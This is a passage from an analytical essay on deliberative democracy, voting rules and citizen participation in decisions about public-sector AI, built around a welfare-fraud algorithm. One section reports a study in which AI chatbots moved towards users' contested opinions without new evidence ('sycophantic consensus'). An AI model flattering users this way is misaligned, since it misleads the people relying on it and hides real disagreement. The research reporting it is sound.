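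One case is the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. "Pragmatists" put the local community first and thought the road helped it. "Preservationists" put the environment first and wanted to close the road because they thought it did harm. "Optimists" also put the environment first, but wanted to keep the road because they thought it would help, for instance if tourists came to care about the forest. In a vote, the Optimists would have sided with the Pragmatists, although evidence that the road damaged the forest could have led them to side with the Preservationists. A citizens' jury that studied the dispute came to see the real choice as closing the road or keeping it in some form, though its members still disagreed about which was better.

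A harder case concerned AIDS policy in Colorado. Between 60 and 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights, met regularly with a mediator. The activists saw AIDS as a public health issue, and the fundamentalists saw it as a moral one. Both wanted to reduce suffering and death, but this did not break the deadlock. They made progress only after each side realised that it would not change the other's values. They then agreed in writing that prevention should suit communities with a range of moral views, and recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men. Each side still found one of these measures objectionable, and after reaching the agreement they began to argue about whether being gay was a choice.

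Amsterdam's developers and the Participation Council arguably lacked even this kind of agreement. An assessor could have asked each side to state the other's objection in terms the other side accepted. The developers would then have had to address the council's point about democratic control, although this would not have settled whether to run the pilot.

Meta-agreement also requires deciding what to leave out. Dryzek and Niemeyer would not treat a factual claim as credible if its only support is research funded or carried out by an interested party. But they would take seriously residents' reports of illness near a source of pollution, even though statistical studies usually fail to confirm such reports. By the same standard, a supplier's own tests would not be enough to show that its model is fair, and applicants' accounts of being investigated would count as evidence.

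Powerful people can also manufacture agreement about what is at stake. During Australia's debate on becoming a republic, opponents of the proposed model portrayed it as a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this led voters to see the choice as one between elitist and non-elitist options. A city could similarly present a welfare algorithm as a choice between modern and outdated administration, and leave out applicants' privacy.

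### Discussion before a vote

Deliberation does not have to replace voting. John Dryzek and Christian List argue in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that discussion can help to create the conditions in which voting gives meaningful results. In a later review, List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes how this might happen:

1. People settle on a common issue, such as how much of a decision to automate.
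2. They agree on how the options line up on that issue.
3. Each person's ranking becomes single-peaked along that line.

Majorities then do not form a cycle, so people can vote without first reaching a consensus. List thinks very few organisations regularly reach one. The Quakers are a common example of an organisation that does.

Discussion can also make it harder to manipulate the list of options. In the earlier Borda count, adding a near-copy of Deploy changed the winner from Modify to Deploy. If the groups had first agreed that the two versions were one option, the supplier would have gained nothing by offering both.

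In a comment on the article, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), Aldred accepts that much of the supposed conflict between the two traditions is illusory. But List cites Aldred's objection that many issues do not fit on one line. List replies that weaker patterns also prevent cycles. For example, it is enough that every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

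A more serious worry is that a group may get orderly rankings by ignoring part of the dispute. If everyone in Amsterdam had agreed to rank the options by how much they automated, the ranking would not have reflected the council's objection about democratic control, which could apply equally to a small algorithm and a large one.

Discussion does not remove the reward for misreporting either. List models discussion as a rule that turns everyone's starting rankings into final ones, and asks whether such a rule can meet five conditions. It must work for any starting rankings, give everyone a consistent final ranking and preserve unanimity. Each person's starting ranking must sometimes affect their final one, and people's final views on any two options must depend only on their starting views about those two. When there are more than two options, the only rule that meets all five conditions leaves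 everyone's ranking unchanged.

List considers the last condition too strict, because learning what others think of Modify may reasonably change someone's view of Deploy and Drop. But without that condition, people may gain by misstating their views during the discussion. For instance, Group C could exaggerate its dislike of Modify to make the others doubt that the changes are worth paying for.

### PACT and the capabilities approach

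*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies deliberative ideas directly to AI projects. It was written for researchers who describe their work as "AI for social good", a label broad enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing. Under its framework, PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), the community that a project affects decides what counts as good.

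They reject summed utility as the test of a good project, partly for familiar reasons. A project can raise total utility while overlooking minorities, violating rights or worsening inequality, and people's stated preferences may reflect bad circumstances. Distributional weights would address only the objection about inequality. They also argue that a simple calculation cannot settle a choice such as whether to use contact-tracing apps in a pandemic, since the answer depends on how people value health and privacy.

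Bondi and colleagues instead use the *capabilities approach* of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value, such as being healthy or taking part in politics. It depends on the person's own traits, the resources they can use, and their social and material surroundings. Two applicants may have the same legal right to appeal a decision, but one who cannot read the letter or find an adviser lacks the capability to do so. An assessor who asks about capabilities would notice this difference even if both applicants said they were satisfied.

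Nussbaum proposed a list of central capabilities for everyone. Bondi and colleagues prefer to let each community choose its own, and suggest looking for *fertile* opportunities, which tend to secure other opportunities. Prompt benefit payments might be one, because they help people keep a home and look for work.

A project counts as good under PACT only if it takes concrete steps towards giving everyone in the affected community such opportunities. It does not qualify if it benefits some people by reducing others' ability to choose the lives they value. If the wellbeing scores in the example roughly reflect capabilities, neither Deploy nor Modify qualifies, since both leave group C worse off than Drop.

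But Bondi and colleagues also give priority to the most vulnerable, which could favour a different verdict. Group B is worst off now, with a score of 3, and would gain from either version of the system. Group C would be worst off only if the city chose Deploy or Modify. The framework has no rule for deciding between people who are already badly off and people the project would make badly off.

To put the approach into practice, Bondi and colleagues offer guiding questions, worded so that nobody can answer with a simple yes or no. They want to avoid a checklist that gives a project a cheap seal of approval. The main questions fall into three stages:

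| Stage | What researchers should ask | What this might involve for Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Working with the community | Who is affected, and who represents marginalised groups? How will researchers pay participants, handle different views and concerns, sustain the work and end the partnership? | Finding representatives of full-time parents and migrant women as well as benefit recipients in general |
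| Choosing the aims | What do people want to be able to do? What matters most to the most vulnerable? Would one opportunity secure others? Do the project's values match the community's? | Asking whether applicants care more about quick payment, privacy or avoiding later debts |
| Judging the results | How has the system changed everyone's opportunities? Has it reduced any, and do people accept the trade-off? What should the researchers' own role be? | Asking applicants whether they could contest a flag and pay their rent while they waited |

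Participation can change what researchers work on. Some members of the team helped organise two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai with health officials, non-profit organisations and other experts. They report that the participants quickly identified needs that AI researchers alone would not have considered. But the approach takes much more time and money than ordinary AI research. Bondi and colleagues also warn that it can become exploitative if researchers take people's knowledge without paying them or staying in touch.

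Bondi and colleagues illustrate the risk of a simple vote with an imagined community in which most people want a heavily polluting factory near a river. Residents of the site object that it would severely damage their quality of life. Bondi and colleagues argue that the residents' concerns must get "due weight", because nobody's basic opportunities are merely a means to other people's welfare. Groups A and B could likewise outvote C by 75 to 25.

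The example is a good argument against relying on a bare majority, but it does not show that deliberation would protect the people at the site. The majority might listen carefully and still want the factory. Bondi and colleagues hope that with good moderation and suitable tools, people will find an overlapping consensus, a core set of decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. Bondi and colleagues also allow for more sophisticated voting methods.

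If no overlap appears, they say the project may have to end. They advise researchers to consult people early, so that a serious conflict of values emerges before anyone has invested much. They also want community representatives to share the power to end the project and the partnership with the designers and other stakeholders.

An assessor following this advice in the example would probably recommend Drop if group C still objected after several attempts to improve the system. This resembles the unanimity rule, except that unanimity preserves whatever is already in place. Under PACT, at least on a literal reading, C's representatives could end a system that was already running, so the default is always to have no project.

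This gives C strong protection, but B would have to accept slower decisions. PACT also leaves open how long people should keep looking for agreement, who declares that the search has failed, and whether one representative can end a project that the rest of their group wants. The last question matters because people in C may disagree about whether an improved version is good enough.

### How Polis finds common ground

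The tools that Bondi and colleagues recommend include Polis, an online platform used by vTaiwan, a public consultation programme in Taiwan. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but cannot reply to them. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into clusters. It then searches for statements that have support in every cluster.

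In simplified form, a statement's score is the share of people who agree with it in the first cluster, multiplied by the share in the second, and so on. Suppose the clusters match the three groups in the example, and 75 people agree with each of these statements:

| Statement | A (40) | B (35) | C (25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city should deploy the system" | 40 | 35 | 0 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
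| "The city should tell people why the system flagged them" | 28 | 26 | 21 | 0.70 × 0.74 × 0.84 = 0.44 |

An ordinary count would treat two statements with the same total support as equally popular. The Polis method can rank them differently, because a statement scores badly if even one cluster of participants rejects it. This gives a small group more influence than it would have in a vote, and gives participants a reason to write statements that their opponents might accept.

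However, the software clusters people by how they vote, not by what they stand to lose. Groups B and C both consist of applicants and might vote alike on most statements about waiting times and paperwork. If the software put them in a single cluster of 60, the statement about deploying the system would score 1 × 35/60, or 0.58, and the statement about explanations 0.70 × 47/60, or 0.55. Deployment would then appear to have broader support, although everyone in C still opposed it.

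The search also leaves out how much a statement matters to people and why they agree with it. The groups may all support explanations, which would improve the system, and still be just as divided about whether to have the system at all. Polis also shows the statements that divide the clusters, but a city can publish the popular statements and say little about the divisive ones.

Polis does not by itself meet Gutmann and Thompson's requirement that people exchange reasons, because participants cannot answer one another. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) similarly complains that civic platforms in general offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". A city can still use Polis results to decide what residents should discuss in person.

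### Consensus and hidden conflict

Some critics think the search for consensus is itself a mistake. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, calls the pursuit of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy". She believes conflict between groups is permanent, and that appeals to reason can conceal one group's power over another. In her *agonist* view, opponents should treat each other as legitimate adversaries without expecting the conflict to end.

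Iris Marion Young similarly objected that when a discussion is supposed to concern the common good, the powerful can easily falsely present their own interests as everyone's, while poorer people have to set aside their particular grievances and personal stories. Amsterdam's project manager may have sidelined the Participation Council in a similar way by attributing its opposition to emotion and fear.

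Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that agonists also need some agreement, because people must share some idea of who counts as a legitimate adversary. Mouffe accepts a "conflictual consensus", in which people agree on basic principles but dispute their meaning. Her objection is still a useful warning about meta-agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that accepting an opponent's values too early can weaken a campaign against injustice. To join a discussion, Group C should not have to accept that people who apply for benefits deserve suspicion.

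AI assistants can also hide conflict by agreeing with whoever is using them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, call this learned tendency "sycophantic consensus". In their test, a user expressed a contested opinion, then insisted on a stronger version without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81 per cent of 100. Both models are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves.

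Human annotators judged that only 18 per cent of Claude's changes of position, and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's, rested on good reasons. Low figures were likely because the users in the test had offered no new reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues also admit that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. One annotator might accept only published research, while another might accept an applicant's own experience.

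The study covers conversations between one person and a chatbot, not group discussions. Still, if residents used such chatbots to prepare for a meeting about Smart Check, a taxpayer and an applicant might each arrive more confident that any sensible person would agree with them, without having heard the other's best argument.

Deliberative democrats can accept much of this criticism, because many of them do not treat consensus as the only success. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect discussion to produce agreement in most cases. They ask people to justify their positions in ways that minimise their differences with opponents, so that the two sides can still cooperate on other matters. Reber also argues that clarifying a conflict can be a proper result, and that a group may deliberate, vote and then deliberate again. He would ask whether participants recognise the remaining disagreement as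 legitimate.

In the invented example, a report of the disagreement could say that all three groups accept the table of effects, that A and B support Deploy for its savings and speed, and that C rejects it because of the harm to wrongly investigated applicants. It could also say which changes would alter C's view and when the city must reconsider. Without a date or another trigger for review, officials could record the objection and forget it.

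The Participation Council's letter of March 2022 was close to a record of this kind, but it didn't oblige anyone to reopen the decision. Twenty months later, the alderman stopped the pilot over the risk of discrimination, which had been the council's first objection.

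## What experiments show about deliberation and disagreement

Amsterdam's developers met the Participation Council several times, and the council still advised the city to stop. We cannot tell from one dispute whether that outcome is typical or whether better-organised talks would have ended differently. Researchers have studied discussion under more controlled conditions since the 1990s, often in *deliberative polls*. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend together. The participants receive a balanced briefing, talk in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the interview questions again.

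### Thirteen issues in nine polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine of these polls to test whether discussion leads to meta-agreement. Participants had ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues. Nine concerned electricity in Texas. The other four were the British monarchy, the Australian head of state, and two questions around New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and whether towns should share property tax revenue.

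If people agree on what a dispute is about, their rankings should be single-peaked along one shared line. In a large group somebody nearly always breaks the pattern, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came:

S = *m* ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number of them whose rankings fit the same line. In the original example with groups A, B and C, everyone fits the line Deploy, Modify, Drop, so S is 1. In the later version, where the majority preferences formed a cycle, A and B fit that line but C does not, because it ranks Modify last. No other line fits more than 65 people, so S is 0.75. If nobody ranks options as tied, S cannot fall below two-thirds with three options, one-third with four or about 0.13 with five.

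| Prominence of the issue | Issues | Mean S before | Mean S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas energy policies, New Haven tax sharing) | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High (British monarchy, Australian head of state, New Haven airport) | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |

The mean rise was 0.101 across all thirteen issues and 0.134 across the ten less prominent ones. On the three most prominent issues there was no rise on average.

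The participants did not generally come closer to agreeing on the best option. List and colleagues measured this by summing the squares of each option's share of first choices, which gives roughly the chance that two random participants have the same favourite. This figure fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four issues. In a poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, for example, 69 per cent of those with a single favourite initially chose wind or solar power. Afterwards 51 per cent chose energy conservation and 29 per cent wind or solar, so first choices became more divided, even though S rose from 0.405 to 0.556.

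Part of that rise has a simpler explanation than meta-agreement. Someone who ranks two options joint first does not count as single-peaked, so S also rises when people who had no single favourite acquire one. Of the 232 SWEPCO participants, 149 had a single favourite before the weekend and 224 had one afterwards. Among people with a favourite, the share who fitted the best line fell from about 63 to 58 per cent. The same calculation for all thirteen issues cuts the mean rise roughly in half, to about 0.05. Forming an opinion is a benefit of discussion, but it does not mean that people agree more about what divides them.

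Discussion sometimes produced agreement. Before the Australian poll's weekend of discussion, 21 per cent of participants with a favourite option wanted a president appointed by parliament, the model on offer in the 1999 referendum. After the weekend, 64 per cent did. Australian voters, few of whom had discussed the question at such length, rejected the model shortly afterwards.

Participants' scores on factual questions also rose, by an average of 22 percentage points. S rose by 0.147 among those who knew most at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. List and colleagues take this as evidence that people were thinking about the issues and not just copying politicians they liked. However, those who knew most at the end may have differed from the others in many ways before the weekend began.

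### An experiment in New Haven

A before-and-after comparison cannot show which part of the experience changed people's rankings. People might have changed their minds while reading the briefing at home or talking to their families. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues therefore built an experiment into the New Haven poll, which they report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. They randomly chose eight small groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss tax sharing first, and had everyone fill in the questionnaire between the two sessions.

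On tax sharing, S rose by 0.21 in the half that had just discussed it and by 0.07 in the other half. After the two halves swapped topics, S rose by 0.21 in the half now discussing tax sharing and fell by 0.02 in the half that had already discussed it. Opinions followed a similar pattern. The half that discussed tax sharing first moved 0.31 points, on a scale from −1 to 1, away from full local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. The other half hardly moved until it discussed the topic too.

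The airport discussions had little effect. S rose only from 0.77 to 0.81 over the whole poll, and the two halves did not clearly differ. Farrar and colleagues suspect that people had already thought about the airport, since the main regional newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. This is plausible, but two issues are too few to rule out other explanations. The sample was also small, since only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended.

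Most residents know little about welfare algorithms, so a weekend of discussion might well help them see what the choice involves. But the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council had already studied Smart Check and formed a view, and the New Haven results give less reason to expect discussion to reorganise the views of people like them.

In 2021, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulated people who revise their rankings after hearing other people's. Discussion tended to bring the rankings closer to a pattern that is looser than single-peakedness because it lets several options share first place. That pattern can also keep majority decisions consistent. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group rankings instead of removing them, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement. The simulations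 show that discussion can fail in this way, but not how often it does among real people.

### Polarisation, conformity and domination

Some critics expect discussion to distort opinion. Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded people usually become more extreme in their views when they talk, partly because they hear more arguments on one side and partly because they want the others' approval. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie assembled small groups in Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and in the more conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less with one another. If a city consulted groups A and C at separate meetings, their views might likewise move further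 apart.

Deliberative polls mix people with different views, and the results are much milder. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 polls with 5,736 participants, mostly in the United States and Britain. Each of their 2,601 cases was one small group's opinions on one issue, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Possible distortion | What would happen to the group | Share of cases | Average result |
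|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Members' opinions become less spread out | 59.5% | Standard deviation falls by 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | The average moves 0.022 the other way |
| Domination | The average moves towards the initial view of men, richer members or better-educated members | 44.7% to 48.5% | From 0.015 away from that view to 0.008 towards it |

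If discussion had no systematic effect, each distortion would occur in about half of the cases. By that standard, the groups became slightly more uniform but showed no general tendency towards polarisation or domination, even though the average participant moved by a fifth of the scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income.

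These averages are reassuring about the method but do not guarantee a fair discussion in any one group. In nearly half of the cases, the group moved towards the view its advantaged members held at the start. The measure also covers only changes of opinion, so a meeting in which taxpayers interrupted benefit applicants all day would count as free of domination if nobody's opinion changed. James Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, co-wrote this study and the two before it, so more tests by other researchers would be useful.

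Luskin and colleagues attribute the mild results to three features of the design. Participants do not have to reach a joint decision, so they have less reason to conform. Moderators strongly discourage shows of hands and other early declarations of support for an option. Random selection, followed by random assignment to small groups, exposes people to a wider range of views than ordinary conversation would. The explanation is reasonable, but the study compares opinions before and after discussion rather than comparing groups with and without each feature.

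In 2012 Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker reported an experiment that varied the number of women in a group and the group's decision rule. Women generally had less voice and authority than men. The gap disappeared when women were few and the group had to be unanimous, or when women were many and the group decided by majority vote. A small minority may therefore get a better hearing if the others need its agreement, although benefit applicants deliberating with taxpayers may not behave like women in a laboratory group.

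A city that wants a recommendation on an AI project could ask a group for a joint verdict, but this may encourage members to conform. If the city instead collects private opinions at the end, as deliberative polls do, it still needs a rule for turning them into a decision.

### What AI mediators try to achieve

Trained moderators are expensive, and people rarely have a spare weekend. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to assist discussion. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. It works in four steps:

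1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

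In experiments with 5,734 participants in total, people chose the machine's statement over one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and their opinions often moved closer together. The human mediators were other participants, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the machine would perform against a professional. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

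The system looks for wording that the members will endorse. This helps a group draft a joint statement but, as with Polis, may not settle a dispute about whether to go ahead with a project.

Later work has instead tried to improve how people prepare for discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that questions people before they talk to one another. It asks them to state their view, separate what they know from what they assume, and imagine how an opponent would reason. It is not supposed to argue for either side.

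The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 online groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition in public, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers then rated each discussion on an established quality index, on which discussions score higher when participants give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for consensus.

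Groups that had used the chatbot scored moderately higher than groups that had watched the video, with about 62 per cent of them beating the median video group. The written exercise produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot helped mainly in groups whose members had disagreed at the start, and made no clear difference in the others.

The chatbot's effect on opinions was more modest. After the seven minutes, 30 per cent of chatbot users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent after the written exercise and 17 per cent after the video. By the end of the group discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by similar amounts. The gap between the two most opposed members of a group narrowed by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Chatbot users also reported more empathy with opponents than people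 who did the written exercise, but most such differences had faded by the end.

Gemma 4, the language model that questioned the participants, also graded their discussions, so its quality scores may be too high for arguments that resembled its own style. Li and colleagues checked the grades against those of another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

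*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) treats finding consensus as a skill that people can practise. Its system draws on interviews with 90 people about the minimum wage and about whether firms should hire domestic applicants first. Users draft a policy, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. In a trial with 44 students, those who saw only the percentages learned little about why support rose or fell. Students who could also hear the interviewees explain their views reported understanding other perspectives better, and their proposals acknowledged more viewpoints. But the proposals with the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus, so a student could do well by satisfying most of the interviewees and ignoring a few who would be badly hurt.

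Consensus may be the wrong aim for some disputes. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss conflicts such as abortion, in which people's positions are part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. They criticise chatbots that researchers judge by how far the chatbots move people towards the centre of a scale. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the chatbot. The same doubt applies to the narrowing gaps in the self-reflection experiment.

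CONSIDER, a prototype, lets a person practise disagreeing. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and the user confirms or corrects its summary. A second agent builds a stable opposing position, so that the opponent does not gradually come to agree with the user. A third defends that position and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. The system then analyses the conversation and shows the user where the two positions agreed and differed.

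Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER helps. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and raised concerns. Users might treat the exercise as a contest, harden their original views, or come to prefer polite conversations with a machine to difficult ones with people. Language models may also offer a narrower range of opposing views than real opponents hold. An official who practised against a simulated welfare applicant might still be unprepared for an objection like the Participation Council's about democratic control.

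The tools therefore define success differently:

| Tool | What the AI does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Drafts and revises a group statement | Members endorse the statement |
| AI-guided self-reflection | Questions people before they meet | The discussion is better reasoned and more respectful |
| Agora | Predicts support for a draft policy | Users learn to write proposals with broad support |
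| Depolarising chatbots | Talk to one person about a divisive issue | The person's opinion becomes less extreme |
| CONSIDER | Defends an opposing position | The person understands both positions better |

An organiser who chooses one of these tools also chooses an aim for the meeting, which the participants may not share. If group C wants the city to record its refusal, a system that keeps rewriting the statement until everyone can sign it will not help.

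### Residents who judged uses of AI

A minipublic is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who study a question and make recommendations. In an early use of minipublics to study AI, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues held two five-day citizens' juries in Britain with 18 members each. The jurors chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical uses, but in the other scenarios they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy. So even a small jury can distinguish between uses of AI, and a city should probably ask about each use separately.

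Snohomish County in Washington State held a larger exercise in the spring of 2026, after reporters revealed that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT for emails, speeches and even policy drafts. Barrett and Greene report that the organiser, a non-profit called Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers to reach people who might have no permanent address. It then selected participants from those who replied so that the group would match the county's population.

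Accounts differ on how many people took part, but Civic Genius probably selected 40 people, of whom 29 took part. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 residents deliberated over three weekends, and National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 began in May. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, counts 29. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also gives 29, and says they worked for around 40 hours. That would make about 1,160 hours in all, which fits New America's own figure of "more than 1,000 hours of collective work".

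The members heard from academics, lawyers and AI companies, and acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim trying to get help from an automated emergency line. Many had arrived with strong views. A software engineer who used AI every day said he had come to think more about its social effects. Another member, who had hoped to stop the county from using AI, came to see its value for translation. She still had serious concerns, but described the discussions as respectful.

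On the last day the members voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass. According to New America, 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Some would require staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and leave final decisions to humans. Others would give residents legal recourse if their data leaked, and create a board of experts, residents and staff to oversee the county's systems. The final report also listed the proposals that won between 50 and 80 per cent, and described them as having "broad support".

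One failed proposal would have had the county use AI to help employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. KNKX reports that it received 79 per cent of the vote, which is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one fewer than it needed. The members had also argued about what error rate should make the county stop using a system. One group suggested anything above 15 per cent, and others thought 5 per cent more appropriate.

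A high threshold, like unanimity, favours whatever is already in place. A threshold of 80 per cent protects minorities from new proposals. In the invented example, it would let the 25 people in group C block Deploy. But Snohomish County already used AI in several services, including licence plate readers and a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask. There the threshold made it harder to recommend restrictions, because a fifth of the members could block one.

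The organisers also limited the discussion to matters the county controls. Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI on environmental grounds, complained that the facilitators kept steering people away from the subject. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to add as an appendix. Several members were unhappy that no county staff came to answer questions. A county spokeswoman said the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

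The assembly's recommendations did not bind the county, though council members had said they would consider writing them into law. The assembly was due to present its report on 8 July. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's formal recognition the following week. This recognition does not itself change how any department uses AI.

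### Participants and people at risk

A randomly selected group can represent a county fairly and still miss the people a system endangers. If 2 per cent of residents were at serious risk of a wrongful investigation, a random group of 29 would include none of them about 56 per cent of the time. Matching the group to the population by age, sex and ethnicity would not reliably solve this, because those categories do not show who is about to apply for benefits.

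The same problem limits what a city can learn from the experiments. Most participants in deliberative polls discussed policies that would affect them only modestly, and Li and colleagues recruited people online for a paid session of about half an hour. Someone who has lost a month's benefits to a mistaken flag is likely to have firmer views and better reasons for distrust. In the New Haven poll, discussion had little effect on the issue people already knew well, so it could have less effect on such a person too.

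Participants in an experiment also have little to gain by bluffing. When a city is deciding whether to deploy a system, groups may exaggerate their objections or refuse concessions until they see what others will offer. An experiment with people who have nothing to lose will probably underestimate such bluffing.

A city could reserve places for recent applicants and pay them to attend. It could also let them meet separately first to compare experiences before facing officials and taxpayers. Sunstein sees value in separate meetings for people who would otherwise stay silent, although he also expects opinions to become more extreme in such meetings. A useful experiment would randomly assign some applicants to meet separately first and others to go straight into mixed groups, then compare how often the applicants' objections changed the final recommendation in each case.

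## Who counts as affected, and who can stop a project

A city that reserves places for recent applicants has already decided that they count. Every way of judging a project starts from a decision like this. Adding up wellbeing requires a list of people, voting requires an electorate, and a veto requires somebody to hold it. In the invented example, leaving a group off the list can change which option has the largest total:

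| People counted | Deploy | Modify | Drop | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 585 | 550 | 455 | Deploy |
| Everyone except A (residents who pay) | 305 | 310 | 255 | Modify |
| Everyone except B (applicants who want speed) | 305 | 340 | 350 | Drop |
| Everyone except C (applicants at risk) | 560 | 450 | 305 | Deploy |

Each group could easily be left out. A panel of only the people the system decides about would leave out group A. Group B might stay silent because few people campaign for faster paperwork. Members of group C might not know they have anything in common until the first wrongful investigations.

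### Affected by a decision or bound by it

Political theorists call the question of who belongs in the electorate the *boundary problem*. Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that people cannot settle it by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote on it.

One answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. This fits the common belief that people should have a say in what happens to them, but it is hard to apply. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on the outcome. For example, noise from a data centre disturbs the neighbours only if the town approves the project, so nobody can list the affected people until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

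The main alternative is to include everyone who has to obey the decision. The political theorist Robert Dahl held that the electorate should contain "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions" it makes. This produces a shorter list that mostly matches existing borders. But if a city approves a data centre beside a house just outside its border, the family living there gets no vote because the city's decisions don't bind them, while a resident on the far side of the city who will never hear the data centre does.

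It can also be unclear who a decision will bind. *What Would Dahl Say?*, by O'Flynn and Sood, discusses a deliberative poll on education reform in Northern Ireland that admitted only parents of school-aged children. Any reform would have bound people who had children later, and other adults would have helped pay for it. Parents whose children had left school could have described what the system was like. A welfare algorithm raises the same difficulty, since a resident with a secure job today may apply for benefits next year.

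The choice of principle matters most when a project's harms are local and its benefits are widely spread. Suppose that each year a data centre does €500 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours and gives €1 of benefit to each of a million users elsewhere. The gains are twice the losses, but the neighbours would reject the project unanimously if they alone decided. If everyone affected had an equal vote, the users would win by a million to 1,000. They would still win if each of them gained only ten cents, although the losses would then be five times the gains. If votes were weighted by stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend, the side with more at stake in total would win in both cases.

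Some affected people, such as future users and workers abroad who prepare training data, cannot take part at all. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. A city that buys a chatbot slightly affects such workers, but has no authority over them and no practical way to give them a vote. It could require suppliers to meet standards for pay and counselling. That might protect the workers, but the city would be deciding for them what they need, and some might prefer more work to better conditions.

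### Drawing the groups

The way officials sort people into groups doesn't change the total of everyone's wellbeing or the result of an ordinary majority vote, but it can change the result of methods that count groups. The table shows the results of three of these methods for the example. The first averages the rescaled scores from the multi-actor analysis, the second gives each group one vote, and the third is the equal bargain in which the city drops the system if talks fail.

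| Method | A, B and C separate | C splits in two | A and B merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores for Deploy, Modify, Drop | 67, 57, 33 | 50, 58, 50 | 50, 58, 50 |
| Deploy against Drop, one vote per group | 2–1 | 2–2 | 1–1 |
| Payment to C for accepting Deploy | 168 points | 190 points | 190 points |

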